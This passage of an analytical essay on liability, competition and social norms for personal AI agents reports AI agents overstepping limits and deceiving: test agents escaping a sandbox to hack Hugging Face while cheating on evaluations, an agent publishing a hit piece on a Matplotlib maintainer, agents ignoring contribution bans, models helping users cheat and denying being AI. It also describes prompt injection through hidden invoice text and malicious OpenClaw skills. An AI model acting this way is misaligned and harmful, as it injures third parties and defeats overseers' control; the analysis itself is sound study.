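Product liability can be easier to establish, because for some defects the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts used to doubt that software was a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the death of a teenage user, and the parties later settled. A new EU directive expressly counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so it might help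 someone whose agent had wiped her private emails, but not someone whose agent had booked an overpriced hotel room. It also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, and this exemption may well cover OpenClaw.

Another possibility is vicarious liability, under which employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. Extending it to AI agents would most help outsiders who have no contract with the agent's user or developer, such as the person who lost a place on the Australian gym's waiting list. A court would first have to decide who counts as the employer. The user chose the task, but the provider usually writes the standing instructions and can correct a fault in every copy. The court would also have to judge the agent's actions as if a person had taken them, because software can't commit a legal wrong.

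### Who can prevent the mistake most cheaply

Lawyers who study economics often recommend putting a loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, called this party the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong and costs $200, an expected loss of $0.20 a purchase. The provider can halve the error rate by spending $0.05 a purchase on better checks.

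| Cost per purchase | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| To the provider, if it bears the losses | $0.20 | $0.15 |
| To the provider, if users bear the losses | $0.00 | $0.05 |
| To the provider and users together | $0.20 | $0.15 |

The checks cost $0.05 per purchase and prevent $0.10 of losses, so a provider that bears the losses will buy them. If users bear the losses, the provider gains only if the checks attract customers, and users can't choose the safer agent if they can't see the error rate. They won't learn it from experience either, because someone who makes 50 purchases a year would have a bad one about every 20 years with the worse agent and every 40 with the better one. Over ten million purchases, leaving out the checks would save the provider $500,000 and cost its users an extra $1 million.

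In theory, negligence law should also make the provider buy the checks. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are careless if they omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Here the checks cost $0.05 and could be expected to prevent $0.10 of harm. But to recover her $200, the user would have to prove the error rate and the cost of the checks, which only the provider knows. A rule that made the provider refund every such loss, whether or not it had been careless, would avoid this problem.

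Sometimes, though, the user can prevent a mistake more cheaply than the provider. Suppose she moves house and forgets to change the delivery address in her agent's settings, so a $200 pair of headphones goes to her old flat. Changing the address would have taken her a minute, worth about $0.42 if her time is worth $25 an hour. The provider could instead ask all users to confirm their address at every purchase. If one purchase in 5,000 would otherwise go to an old address, this would save at most $0.04 per purchase but take ten seconds of the user's time, worth about $0.07. It makes more sense for the user to bear this loss, since a guaranteed refund would give her less reason to update her settings. But if the agent can see from her inbox that she has moved, the provider may be able to prevent the mistake more cheaply.

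The provider should clearly answer for the $340 room, because a few lines of ordinary software can compare a price with a limit. The $640 room is a closer case, because the provider could make the agent show her the price before paying, and she could have explained what she meant by "good". They might split the loss, with her bearing the first $50 and the provider bearing the rest, so that both have a reason to be careful.

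A provider that has to pay for mistakes may add approval prompts so that it can blame the user for clicking "yes". Anthropic's testers readily approved dangerous commands, so a court should be reluctant to shift a loss to a user merely because she approved a request, especially if she had already answered dozens that day.

### When a fraudster deceives the agent

The fraudster who sold the nonexistent room ought to repay the $810, but victims can rarely find the fraudster, so they turn to their banks. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published on 2 December 2026, explains how British law might treat such a loss. Its hypothetical example is a very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money without the owner clicking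 or approving anything.

British rules offer two ways to get the money back, but this case doesn't fit either well. Banks must refund payments that the customer did not authorise. But a customer can consent in advance, and the owner let the agent pay invoices, so the bank can argue that the payment was authorised. Since October 2024 banks have also had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which someone tricks a customer into sending money. The rules describe a fraudster who manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", but here the fraudster deceived only software.

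RUSI suggests examining what exactly the customer consented to. Permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details is much narrower than permission to choose whom to pay. On that view, the payment to the fraudster could be unauthorised even though the customer had authorised the agent. This seems the better reading, but providers would have to ask customers to choose between these permissions when setting up an agent, and Yan's participants were not very good at such choices.

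American law has a similar gap. The federal rule on electronic transfers generally doesn't protect a customer from someone she gave her card or password to, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. Its drafters were thinking of an untrustworthy relative, and it is unclear whether this exception applies to an AI agent with her password.

Banks don't want to carry all these losses. UK Finance, which represents British banks and payment firms, wants technology and telecoms companies to do more to prevent fraud, and possibly to contribute money. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), authorised push payment (APP) fraud cost victims £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22 per cent more than a year earlier. Payment firms returned £205.7 million of it. Fraud that started on online platforms made up 58 per cent of cases and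 a third of the losses, or roughly £104 million.

UK Finance's members would save money if others paid, but the cost calculation partly supports them. A marketplace can check a seller before the customer arrives, while the bank may see only an ordinary payment to an unfamiliar account. The bank can still spot a suspicious recipient, though, and would have less reason to look if platforms bore the whole cost. Any charge should depend on how much fraud starts on each platform, because a flat levy would cost a careful marketplace as much as a careless one of the same size.

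Personal agents strengthen the case for making technology companies contribute. RUSI describes how fraudsters copied the website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe brand whose site had closed. In June 2026 a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT included some of the fake shops in its answers to shopping questions. A person could have noticed something odd before paying. If an agent had found the shop and bought the shoes, its provider would have been involved in both the choice of shop and the payment. Liang (2026) reported in *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification* that UK Finance is now asking for clearer verification rules because agents raise new questions about authorisation and liability.

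### Whether existing law is enough

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, wants to try existing law before writing new rules. Zweifel-Keegan describes Ferguson's remarks at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson regards agents as tools, and objects to language that makes them sound like people because it may help companies avoid blame. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan takes to mean that companies will need detailed records of who authorised each task and within what limits.

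Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for itself. Calling an agent a tool is a good answer to that argument, but it doesn't settle who should pay. If someone breaks a neighbour's window with a hammer, he pays for the window, but if the hammer's head flies off and breaks it, the manufacturer may have to. When an agent books a $340 room despite a $300 limit, the user and the provider will each say the other is responsible.

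The FTC also has limited means of repaying victims. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away one of the agency's main ways of obtaining refunds. *FTC oversight hearing* (2026) reported that Senator Maria Cantwell had reintroduced a bill to restore that power. Fines and court orders could still make providers more careful, but they would not return the user's $810.

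The most serious test of existing law so far involved a laboratory's agents. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced that autonomous agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking skills (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, he said, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter described the break-in as an offshoot of a larger effort by the agents to cheat on their tests.

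At the end of September, after the breach, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry had begun before the breach. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the inquiry reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and agents that got out of test environments. Washenko (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* that the FTC had subpoenaed both AI companies by 15 October.

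Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same Senate hearing that negligence, product liability and consumer-protection law could all apply to such incidents. He was less confident about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, because prosecutors have to prove what a person knew or intended. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Ohm as saying that accounts of the breach would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But no employee told the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to this law as it stands.

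Intent also matters for compensation. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out that the act lets victims sue for losses only if someone has violated it. No court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system caused the intrusion. An advocacy group has filed a separate lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer-access law, but it seeks an order against further intrusions rather than damages, so the case won't settle who pays.

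The intent requirement becomes easier to meet as incidents accumulate. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know agents behaved this way. Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2026), notes that courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. Still, knowing that agents sometimes break in is different from intending a particular break-in. The argument may be stronger against an individual user. The gym customer's agent reported that it had cancelled a stranger's reservation, and a user who got such a message and told the agent to carry on could hardly claim ignorance the next time.

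Ohm wants Congress to consider strict liability (paying for harm even without fault) when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley's division between developers and users is sensible, but recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk. A provider that saves $0.05 a purchase by accepting a slightly higher error rate would probably escape liability, as would a user who never looked at her agent's settings.

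### Insurance and defendants who cannot pay

Liability also works badly if the person who caused the harm can't pay for it. Insurance is the usual remedy, but some insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. If a small shop's insurer adopts one, the shop's general business policy might no longer cover harm from its AI agent.

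Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. The same year a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. If insurers charge less for agents with spending caps and good logs, providers have a reason to add these features even if customers never notice them. But insurers need claims data to set fair premiums, and little exists for products that reached the public only this year.

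These policies are for businesses. An ordinary household policy in the United States generally covers injury and damaged property, so it is unlikely to cover a user whose agent defrauds a hotel or deletes a stranger's records. If a self-hosted agent does $300,000 of damage to a small firm and the agent's owner has $4,000 in savings, the firm will recover almost nothing. The owner also has less reason to be careful than a rich person with the same agent, because the owner has only $4,000 to lose.

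The companies that Arbel and colleagues want AIs to run would at least have assets a court could take. Their human owners could also be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. But someone could put $500 into such a company and let its agents take large risks, knowing he would lose little more than that unless a court found him personally at fault. Requiring a minimum level of assets, or insurance like drivers', would reduce this problem for agents that providers offer. Either requirement would be much harder to impose on OpenClaw's users, because nobody has a list of them.

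## What developers and users gain from restraint

A careless provider risks lawsuits and the loss of customers. Premise 4 is that developers and users who face the consequences of an agent's mistakes will choose restraint. Its most optimistic version relies on competition. It assumes that users want agents they can control, can tell which agents are controllable, and can leave one that isn't. Providers that build controllable agents would therefore gain customers, while the others would have to improve or close.

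The argument depends on all of these steps. If users want control but can't recognise it, a provider gains little by offering it. Even if every step holds, competition protects the people who choose the agent, but the agent can also harm others.

### OpenClaw, Muse and the demand for safety

In surveys, people say they want to keep the final decision, but OpenClaw's popularity suggests that many will give up a good deal of safety for a useful program.

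OpenClaw's security problems were public almost from the start. Security researchers found more than 230 malicious skills for it between 27 January and 1 February 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), a notice from a Thai government security team. The skills posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media, and their convincing instructions led users to install the malware themselves. Attackers could exploit another early flaw by getting a user to click a link, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026). *ASTELD* (2026) counts more than 100 security advisories in the five months after OpenClaw became popular. It also cites reports that more than 500,000 installations were reachable from the internet, and that attackers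 could run their own code on over 15,000 of them through known flaws.

People kept adopting OpenClaw after the warnings about malicious skills. Its GitHub stars nearly doubled between mid-February and May, to more than 360,000. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) attributes this growth to convenience and how little it takes to set up. Users seem to have discussed security fairly rarely. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin's *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and found that 162 of them, less than 1 per cent, were relevant to security.

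The developers' priorities were similar. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reported that the main changes in version 2.0 included shared cloud sessions and a rebuilt browser app. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, adds that the new installer postpones complicated configuration so that people can start talking to their agent sooner. This helps attract users, but some will never go back to finish it.

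This is weaker evidence against the optimistic argument than it looks. Many early users were programmers who enjoy experimenting, and some knew the risks and ran OpenClaw on a spare computer. Anyone can read its code, so researchers probably found flaws that would have gone unnoticed in a closed product. Using OpenClaw also doesn't show that anyone who hadn't heard of its flaws was willing to accept them.

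Meta is making the opposite bet with Muse, which SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) describes as a bet that people will adopt agents more readily if they are simple to use and trustworthy. Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, calls the emphasis on privacy a major shift for a company that built its business on customer data. Muse makes users approve every purchase, which risks annoying them, so Meta presumably expects to lose more customers through unwanted purchases than through approval prompts.

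Muse's millions of users don't prove that safety attracts users, because Muse is also free, works inside WhatsApp and is much easier to set up than OpenClaw. A better test would be to let some users turn off purchase approvals and count how many do. Claude Code's users have had a similar choice, and experienced ones often let it run without approvals.

### What a careful buyer can find out

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows what a user who wanted a controllable agent could have learned from public sources by the end of 2025. The researchers searched for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents. Eight concerned safety, such as whether anyone outside the company had tested the agent.

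Each of the 30 agents had eight safety entries, and 135 of the 240 were blank. Agents for businesses had the most gaps, but the 17 chat and browser agents, which are closer to personal agents, still had 66 of their 136 entries blank. Only Anthropic's Claude Code had all eight filled. Nine developers' products had published capability scores, but only five had results from the developer's own safety tests.

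Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself. Most developers that published anything described the underlying model, which is not enough because approval rules, memory and tools are outside the model. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the agents, but none for four others that acted on their own.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout. But once given a task, Perplexity's browser, Comet, carried on by itself, and the user couldn't easily intervene before it finished. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet as an agent, though security researchers had reported several ways to attack it with prompt injection.

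The index records what companies disclose, and its compilers didn't test any agents. A blank may mean a company tested its agent and kept the results private. Thirteen of the 30 products are for businesses, which can question a supplier before signing a contract. However, every company had four weeks to correct its entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments. If customers were choosing agents based on safety, more companies would presumably have wanted to fill the blanks.

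When buyers can't check quality, careful sellers may lose money. The economist George Akerlof made this argument about used cars in 1970, and it applies to agents too. Suppose better checks save a user $3 a month in mistakes and cost the provider $2. If she could tell which agents were careful, she might pay $2.50 more for one, and both she and the provider would gain. But careless providers also advertise their agents as careful. If only half of the agents advertised this way are careful, the claim is worth $1.50 a month to her, which is less than the checks cost. The careful provider then has a reason to drop the checks while still advertising its agent as careful.

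A careful provider could stand out by voluntarily guaranteeing refunds, because matching the guarantee would cost a careless provider more. Muse has the beginnings of such a guarantee. According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, purchases through Stripe's Link come with free returns and free cover for lost or damaged items and price drops. A free return would help a user whose agent bought the wrong headphones, but not one who never found out that her agent had paid too much for the right ones.

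### Bargaining with a weaker agent

Overpaying is a particular risk when agents haggle. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models negotiate over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale price and only the buyer's knew the budget. They made offers until the buyer accepted or gave up, for up to 30 rounds.

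Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of a weaker agent by comparing deals between two copies of a strong negotiator, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which a weaker model replaced one copy. Buyers with the weaker models paid between 1 and 2 per cent more, while sellers with them received between 7 and 14 per cent less. A buyer who paid 2 per cent more for a $20,000 car would lose $400, which could matter to a household.

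Weaker models also made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. One small model accepted prices above its user's budget in about 12 per cent of cases, against under 3 per cent for the stronger models. Some agents with generous budgets told the seller how much they could spend, and then paid more than the retail price. Agents in general bargained less hard when they had more money, and the average discount fell by nearly nine percentage points between the lowest and highest budgets. A user who sets a $1,000 cap at her bank might therefore do better to tell the agent a lower figure.

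These models are old, and Zhu and colleagues simulated the buyers and sellers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and their belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then haggled with each other for a week, with $100 each to spend and no further instructions. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for items such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

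Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of these, each employee had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 in one version, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another.

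The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank the results of all four markets, without telling them which model had acted for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Tossing a coin 28 times would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

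The participants were volunteers from an AI company, and the deals in the mixed markets never went ahead, so nobody lost money to a better agent. People might look more closely at the price of something as expensive as a car, but these participants had all the results in front of them, which shoppers normally don't. Competition will probably penalize an agent that wipes its user's inbox, but it is less likely to penalize one that overpays by a few dollars every time.

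Anthropic found that 46 per cent of participants would pay for an agent to bargain for them, so people may soon be bargaining through agents of very different quality. If providers reserve their strongest models for expensive plans, people on free plans will tend to get worse deals when they bargain with people on those plans. Telling a weak agent to bargain aggressively may not help, since such instructions had no significant effect on prices.

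A user who does notice and wants to leave may have to abandon years of notes and preferences, and some platforms may not admit the agent she wants to move to. The new agent may also have the same weaknesses, since almost all of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues studied relied on one of three model families, GPT, Claude or Gemini. Each provider writes its own approval rules, so switching could still get her better ones, but it might not get her better resistance to prompt injection.

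### How providers make their money

Developers have reasons to want less restraint. An agent that finishes a task without interrupting is more useful and makes a better demonstration. Broad access to a user's accounts lets the agent do more and gives the developer data for training its next model. Developers also benefit from launching early, because an agent that has learned someone's habits is hard to replace. Meta launched Muse before it had finished the strongest privacy feature it was advertising.

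Instinct, an assistant in private testing in August, shows how little restraint a developer may exercise. ClawBeat's *Instinct’s powerful AI assistant is raising privacy and security concerns* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, describes terms of service that let the developer collect screen captures and keyboard input and gave it a perpetual, irrevocable licence to train models on users' material. Testers reported that the assistant kept summarising an inbox after they had disconnected it, and that it sent emails without explicit confirmation. Instinct was still attracting a lot of excitement, but the testers' complaints are an example of the scrutiny that competition depends on.

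The strength of these temptations depends partly on who pays the provider. A provider funded by a $20 monthly subscription earns the same whether its agent books the $270 hotel, the $290 one, or none at all. It loses the $20 if the user cancels, so it has a good reason to avoid mistakes she will notice. But it also pays for computing each time the agent takes a step, and it can save money by using a cheaper model, which the participants in Project Deal might not have complained about.

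A provider that earns a commission wants its users to buy things. Meta expects most people to stay on Muse's free tier, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, so it needs other income, such as its planned fee on sales. Suppose the fee were 3 per cent. A user who made four $200 purchases a month would earn Meta $24 a month, more than the cheaper subscription. If an approval prompt worked as intended and she decided against one of those purchases, Meta would lose $6.

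Advertising gives a provider a reason to learn as much as it can about its users. Meta says that Muse contains no advertising and that its advertising systems don't receive users' conversations. But Axios reported that Meta can use the queries people send to its models unless they opt out. Constantin observes that the promise about advertising is only a policy, which Meta could change. Meta has also promised a protection that is supposed to be harder to reverse. By the end of 2026, it would offer a version of Muse that encrypts a user's data and conversations with a key only the user holds, so that Meta couldn't read them.

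This would be a real restraint, and users could in principle ask outside experts to check it. It would protect users' privacy but not necessarily make the agent loyal to them, since Meta would still write the software. An agent can keep a user's letters private from Meta and still recommend a hotel because the hotel pays a commission.

### Cheating through an agent

So far the user has wanted her agent to behave well. But she gains from its bad behaviour when she tells it to claim falsely that her hotel room had bedbugs. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them.

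In the first experiment, 597 people did a task that psychologists often use to measure honesty. Each person saw the results of ten die rolls and received one cent for every point reported, so someone who rolled a 2 and reported a 6 gained four cents. Some people reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report them and instructed it in one of three ways.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
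|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what the machine should report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The less explicitly people had to state the lie, the more of them cheated. Köbis and colleagues think this is because a vague instruction lets people profit from dishonesty without seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" can't avoid knowing she has asked for a lie, but turning a dial towards profit feels more innocent, even though lying was the only way to increase the profit.

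In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. Those who used it were honest at almost the same rates as in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the instructions made cheating easy, but about half delegated whichever method they were offered. People took advantage of the vague instructions but did not seem to seek them out.

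A third experiment tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how users mostly instruct personal agents. Participants described about a quarter of the instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. Three of the four models tested complied with 98 per cent of requests to cheat fully, and the fourth with 79 per cent. In this experiment and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of such requests, although refusing cost them money.

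Warnings in the models' instructions reduced the cheating. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, which the researchers added to the end of each user's message. General reminders about fairness worked less well. This is a problem for providers because they can't write a separate ban for every lie a user might want to tell.

The stakes were a few cents, and newer models may refuse more often. The results still bear directly on the optimistic argument, especially those of an additional study in which participants saw each agent's past reports and were free to choose any agent. The argument requires both conditions, yet participants preferred the dishonest agents, and they were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

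After trying both, most participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do such a task themselves next time. But the task took only a few minutes, and people may feel differently about arguing with a hotel for $810.

### When other people bear the cost

Competition therefore works best against harms that users suffer and notice. It does less about an agent that takes a commission or negotiates poorly, because the user doesn't see the loss. When the loss falls on someone else, competition may make things worse. An agent that lies to win refunds, or cancels a stranger's place on a gym's waiting list to move its user up, gives that user better service, and she may recommend it to friends.

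Poor security also affects other people. If an attacker takes over one of the exposed OpenClaw installations, its owner may lose her passwords, which gives her some reason to secure it. But the attacker can also use her computer and email account to deceive her friends or attack other computers. She has less reason to spend time preventing that, unless she expects to be liable for the damage.

Even honest users can harm each other by choosing agents that suit them. Hadfield and Koh point out that people often do better in a negotiation if their representative is less eager for a deal than they are, and that such a representative is easy to create with software. Suppose a seller would accept $8,000 for a car and a buyer would pay $9,000. Each tells an agent to insist on at least $700 of the $1,000 between them. The seller's agent won't go below $8,700 and the buyer's won't go above $8,300,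 so both lose the sale. If just one of them had given this instruction, it would probably have worked, so neither wants to be the first to drop it. Project Deal showed no sign of users competing to have the tougher agent, but its participants were colleagues trading small items.

Providers have some commercial reasons to protect outsiders. A hotel that keeps paying refunds for false bedbug complaints may refuse bookings from the agent responsible. If the hotel pays the agent's provider, say Meta, a commission on each booking, Meta will want to keep the hotel's business. That commission tempts Meta to steer users, but it also gives Meta a reason to stop them from cheating the hotel. A provider that earns its money from subscriptions has less to lose by angering a hotel.

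This protects businesses that can refuse to deal with an agent or stop paying its provider. The person on the gym's waiting list could do neither. OpenClaw has no provider that could lose a hotel's business. If an OpenClaw user finds that a dishonest agent gets her more refunds, she has little reason to change its instructions unless she expects to get caught or would be ashamed of what it does.

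## Social and professional norms for using agents

Many people avoid lies they could get away with because they would be ashamed if anyone found out. A guest tempted to make a false complaint about bedbugs may worry less about a lawsuit than about what her friends would think. Premise 5 relies partly on this social pressure to restrain people who have little to fear from a court and nothing to lose in the market.

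### What makes a rule a norm

Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, argues that people follow social norms conditionally: they follow a norm because they expect that other people follow it and think everyone should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the same account. For example, someone at a bus stop waits her turn because the others are waiting and would glare at her if she pushed in. If everybody else started pushing in, she would probably push in too.

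Norms differ from laws, habits, conventions and software defaults. The state lays down laws explicitly and attaches formal penalties to them. A habit, such as brushing one's teeth, doesn't depend on what anyone else does. A convention, such as driving on the right, needs little enforcement because nobody gains by driving on the left alone. Breaking a norm often benefits the person who breaks it, so disapproval is needed to discourage it. A software default operates whether or not users approve of it. For example, Muse asks before it sends an email because Meta programmed it to.

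Bicchieri also reports that people's private views of what is right often predict their behaviour poorly, and that their beliefs about what their group approves of predict it better. Surveys in which people say they would keep the final decision over an AI's work are therefore weak evidence of a norm, because they don't show that people expect this of each other.

### When the one acting can't be embarrassed

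Nesbitt (2026), a satire in the form of an internet standard, observes that the old guidelines for contributing to software projects assumed a contributor who "could experience embarrassment". An agent has no friends whose respect it might lose, so disapproval can only have an effect if it reaches a person who can change what the agent does. Chaffer and colleagues quote a blunter version of this idea, that somebody must feel pain if agents can't.

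That person could be the user, but she has to hear about the complaint and care about it, and the people complaining have to know who she is. It could also be the provider, which usually has a reputation to protect. Delegation also weakens the user's conscience. In the die-rolling experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people who would not tell a lie themselves were often willing to turn a dial towards profit when delegating.

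A developer can also train a model to behave politely and honestly whether or not anyone is watching. This produces something closer to a habit than a norm in Bicchieri's sense, with the advantage that it persists when other agents misbehave. But training can't easily cover every local rule that a gym or a software project makes, and a user may be able to override the trained behavior with one sentence.

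### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. The project had labelled the task a "good first issue", meaning it was suitable for beginners (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project wanted contributions from humans. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice.

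The agent's owner later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh quotes their statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When it reported a comment, the owner usually gave replies like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner said they hadn't read the post before it appeared. After the agent passed on the angry reactions, the owner told it to act more professionally and left it running for six more days.

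Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the owner ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Nobody outside has the agent's full logs, so outsiders cannot check the owner's account. If it is true, the agent's settings were fairly ordinary. Its personality file contained instructions not to "stand down" when it was right, but also not to be an asshole.

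Disapproval had some effect. The agent published an apology, the owner eventually explained themselves, and the account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the owner to shut it down. But the owner never gave a name, so the disapproval could not harm their reputation at work or on their next project.

404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Ars Technica, a technology news site, withdrew an article about the dispute that contained quotations fabricated by an AI. The site had to respond to its readers because it depends on its reputation, whereas the agent's owner could wait for people to lose interest.

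### Rules for contributors

Many open-source projects now have rules about AI. RedMonk's *Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), a running survey that began with 32 organisations, has grown to cover 70. Some ban AI-generated work, but a common approach is to let people use any tool as long as they answer for the result. webpack's *AI Usage Policy* requires contributors to read everything an AI has written for them before asking anyone else to review it. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports many widely used projects, condenses the idea to "Own your commit" in CNCF's *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026). (A commit is a recorded change to the code.)

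NumPy's *AI Policy* bars agents from writing and submitting code on their own. It also asks people not to let AI speak for them in discussions, except to translate or correct grammar. The rules have spread by copying, as when silx's *Policy on generative AI* adopted and summarised NumPy's. Amsterdam, a smaller project, wrote its rule in response to the attack on Shambaugh, under the heading *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans*. The rule allows contributions only from identifiable people who take full responsibility for them.

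This looks like the beginning of a norm. Programmers can see that other projects expect the same thing, and maintainers show their disapproval by closing submissions that break the rules. But the rules only work if somebody reads them, and agents increasingly prepare the contributions.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents find and follow projects' rules on AI contributions, using four coding agents and 106 repair jobs from 49 real projects. When the rules were in a file that the agent's software didn't load automatically, the agents opened it in only 3.5 per cent of runs. Where a project required disclosure of which company's AI had helped, the agents disclosed it correctly in between 17 and 40 per cent of contributions. No agent declined the work in projects that banned AI contributions.

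Putting the exact rule where the agent's software would load it raised disclosure to about 77 per cent for the two best agents. It improved compliance with the bans much less. Three agents still never declined, and the fourth declined in three of 30 runs. Even after a message told them which ban they had broken and asked them to withdraw, agents withdrew at most 23 per cent of the time.

These samples are small, and none of the agents had submitted anything to a live project. The user had also asked for the repair, so an agent that carried on was arguably obeying the user. But the difference between disclosure rules and bans matters for personal agents too. An agent can add a line of disclosure and still finish its task, but respecting a ban means giving up the task, so a hotel or gym that doesn't want agents is asking for something harder than disclosure.

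Another problem, raised in Nesbitt's satire, is that owners who are willing to disclose an agent's involvement will mostly follow the other rules without being asked, and those who aren't won't read them. The document therefore restrains "precisely the set of contributors who did not need constraining", while Premise 5 concerns the other contributors.

### Saying that an agent is an agent

Someone who receives a message may want to know whether a person wrote it, because she might not confide in software or take the time to write it a tactful reply. A plausible norm is that an agent should at least disclose that it is an AI when asked.

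Models mostly disclose that they are AI when asked, if their instructions are neutral. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in text with questions such as "Are you a human?" When instructed simply to be a helpful assistant, most of them nearly always answered that they were AI. When the instructions gave the model a human persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below half for most of them. When the instructions forbade admitting to being AI, every model disclosed less than 1.5 per cent of the time. Adding a general rule to always disclose when asked raised the rate, but it stayed below 25 per cent.

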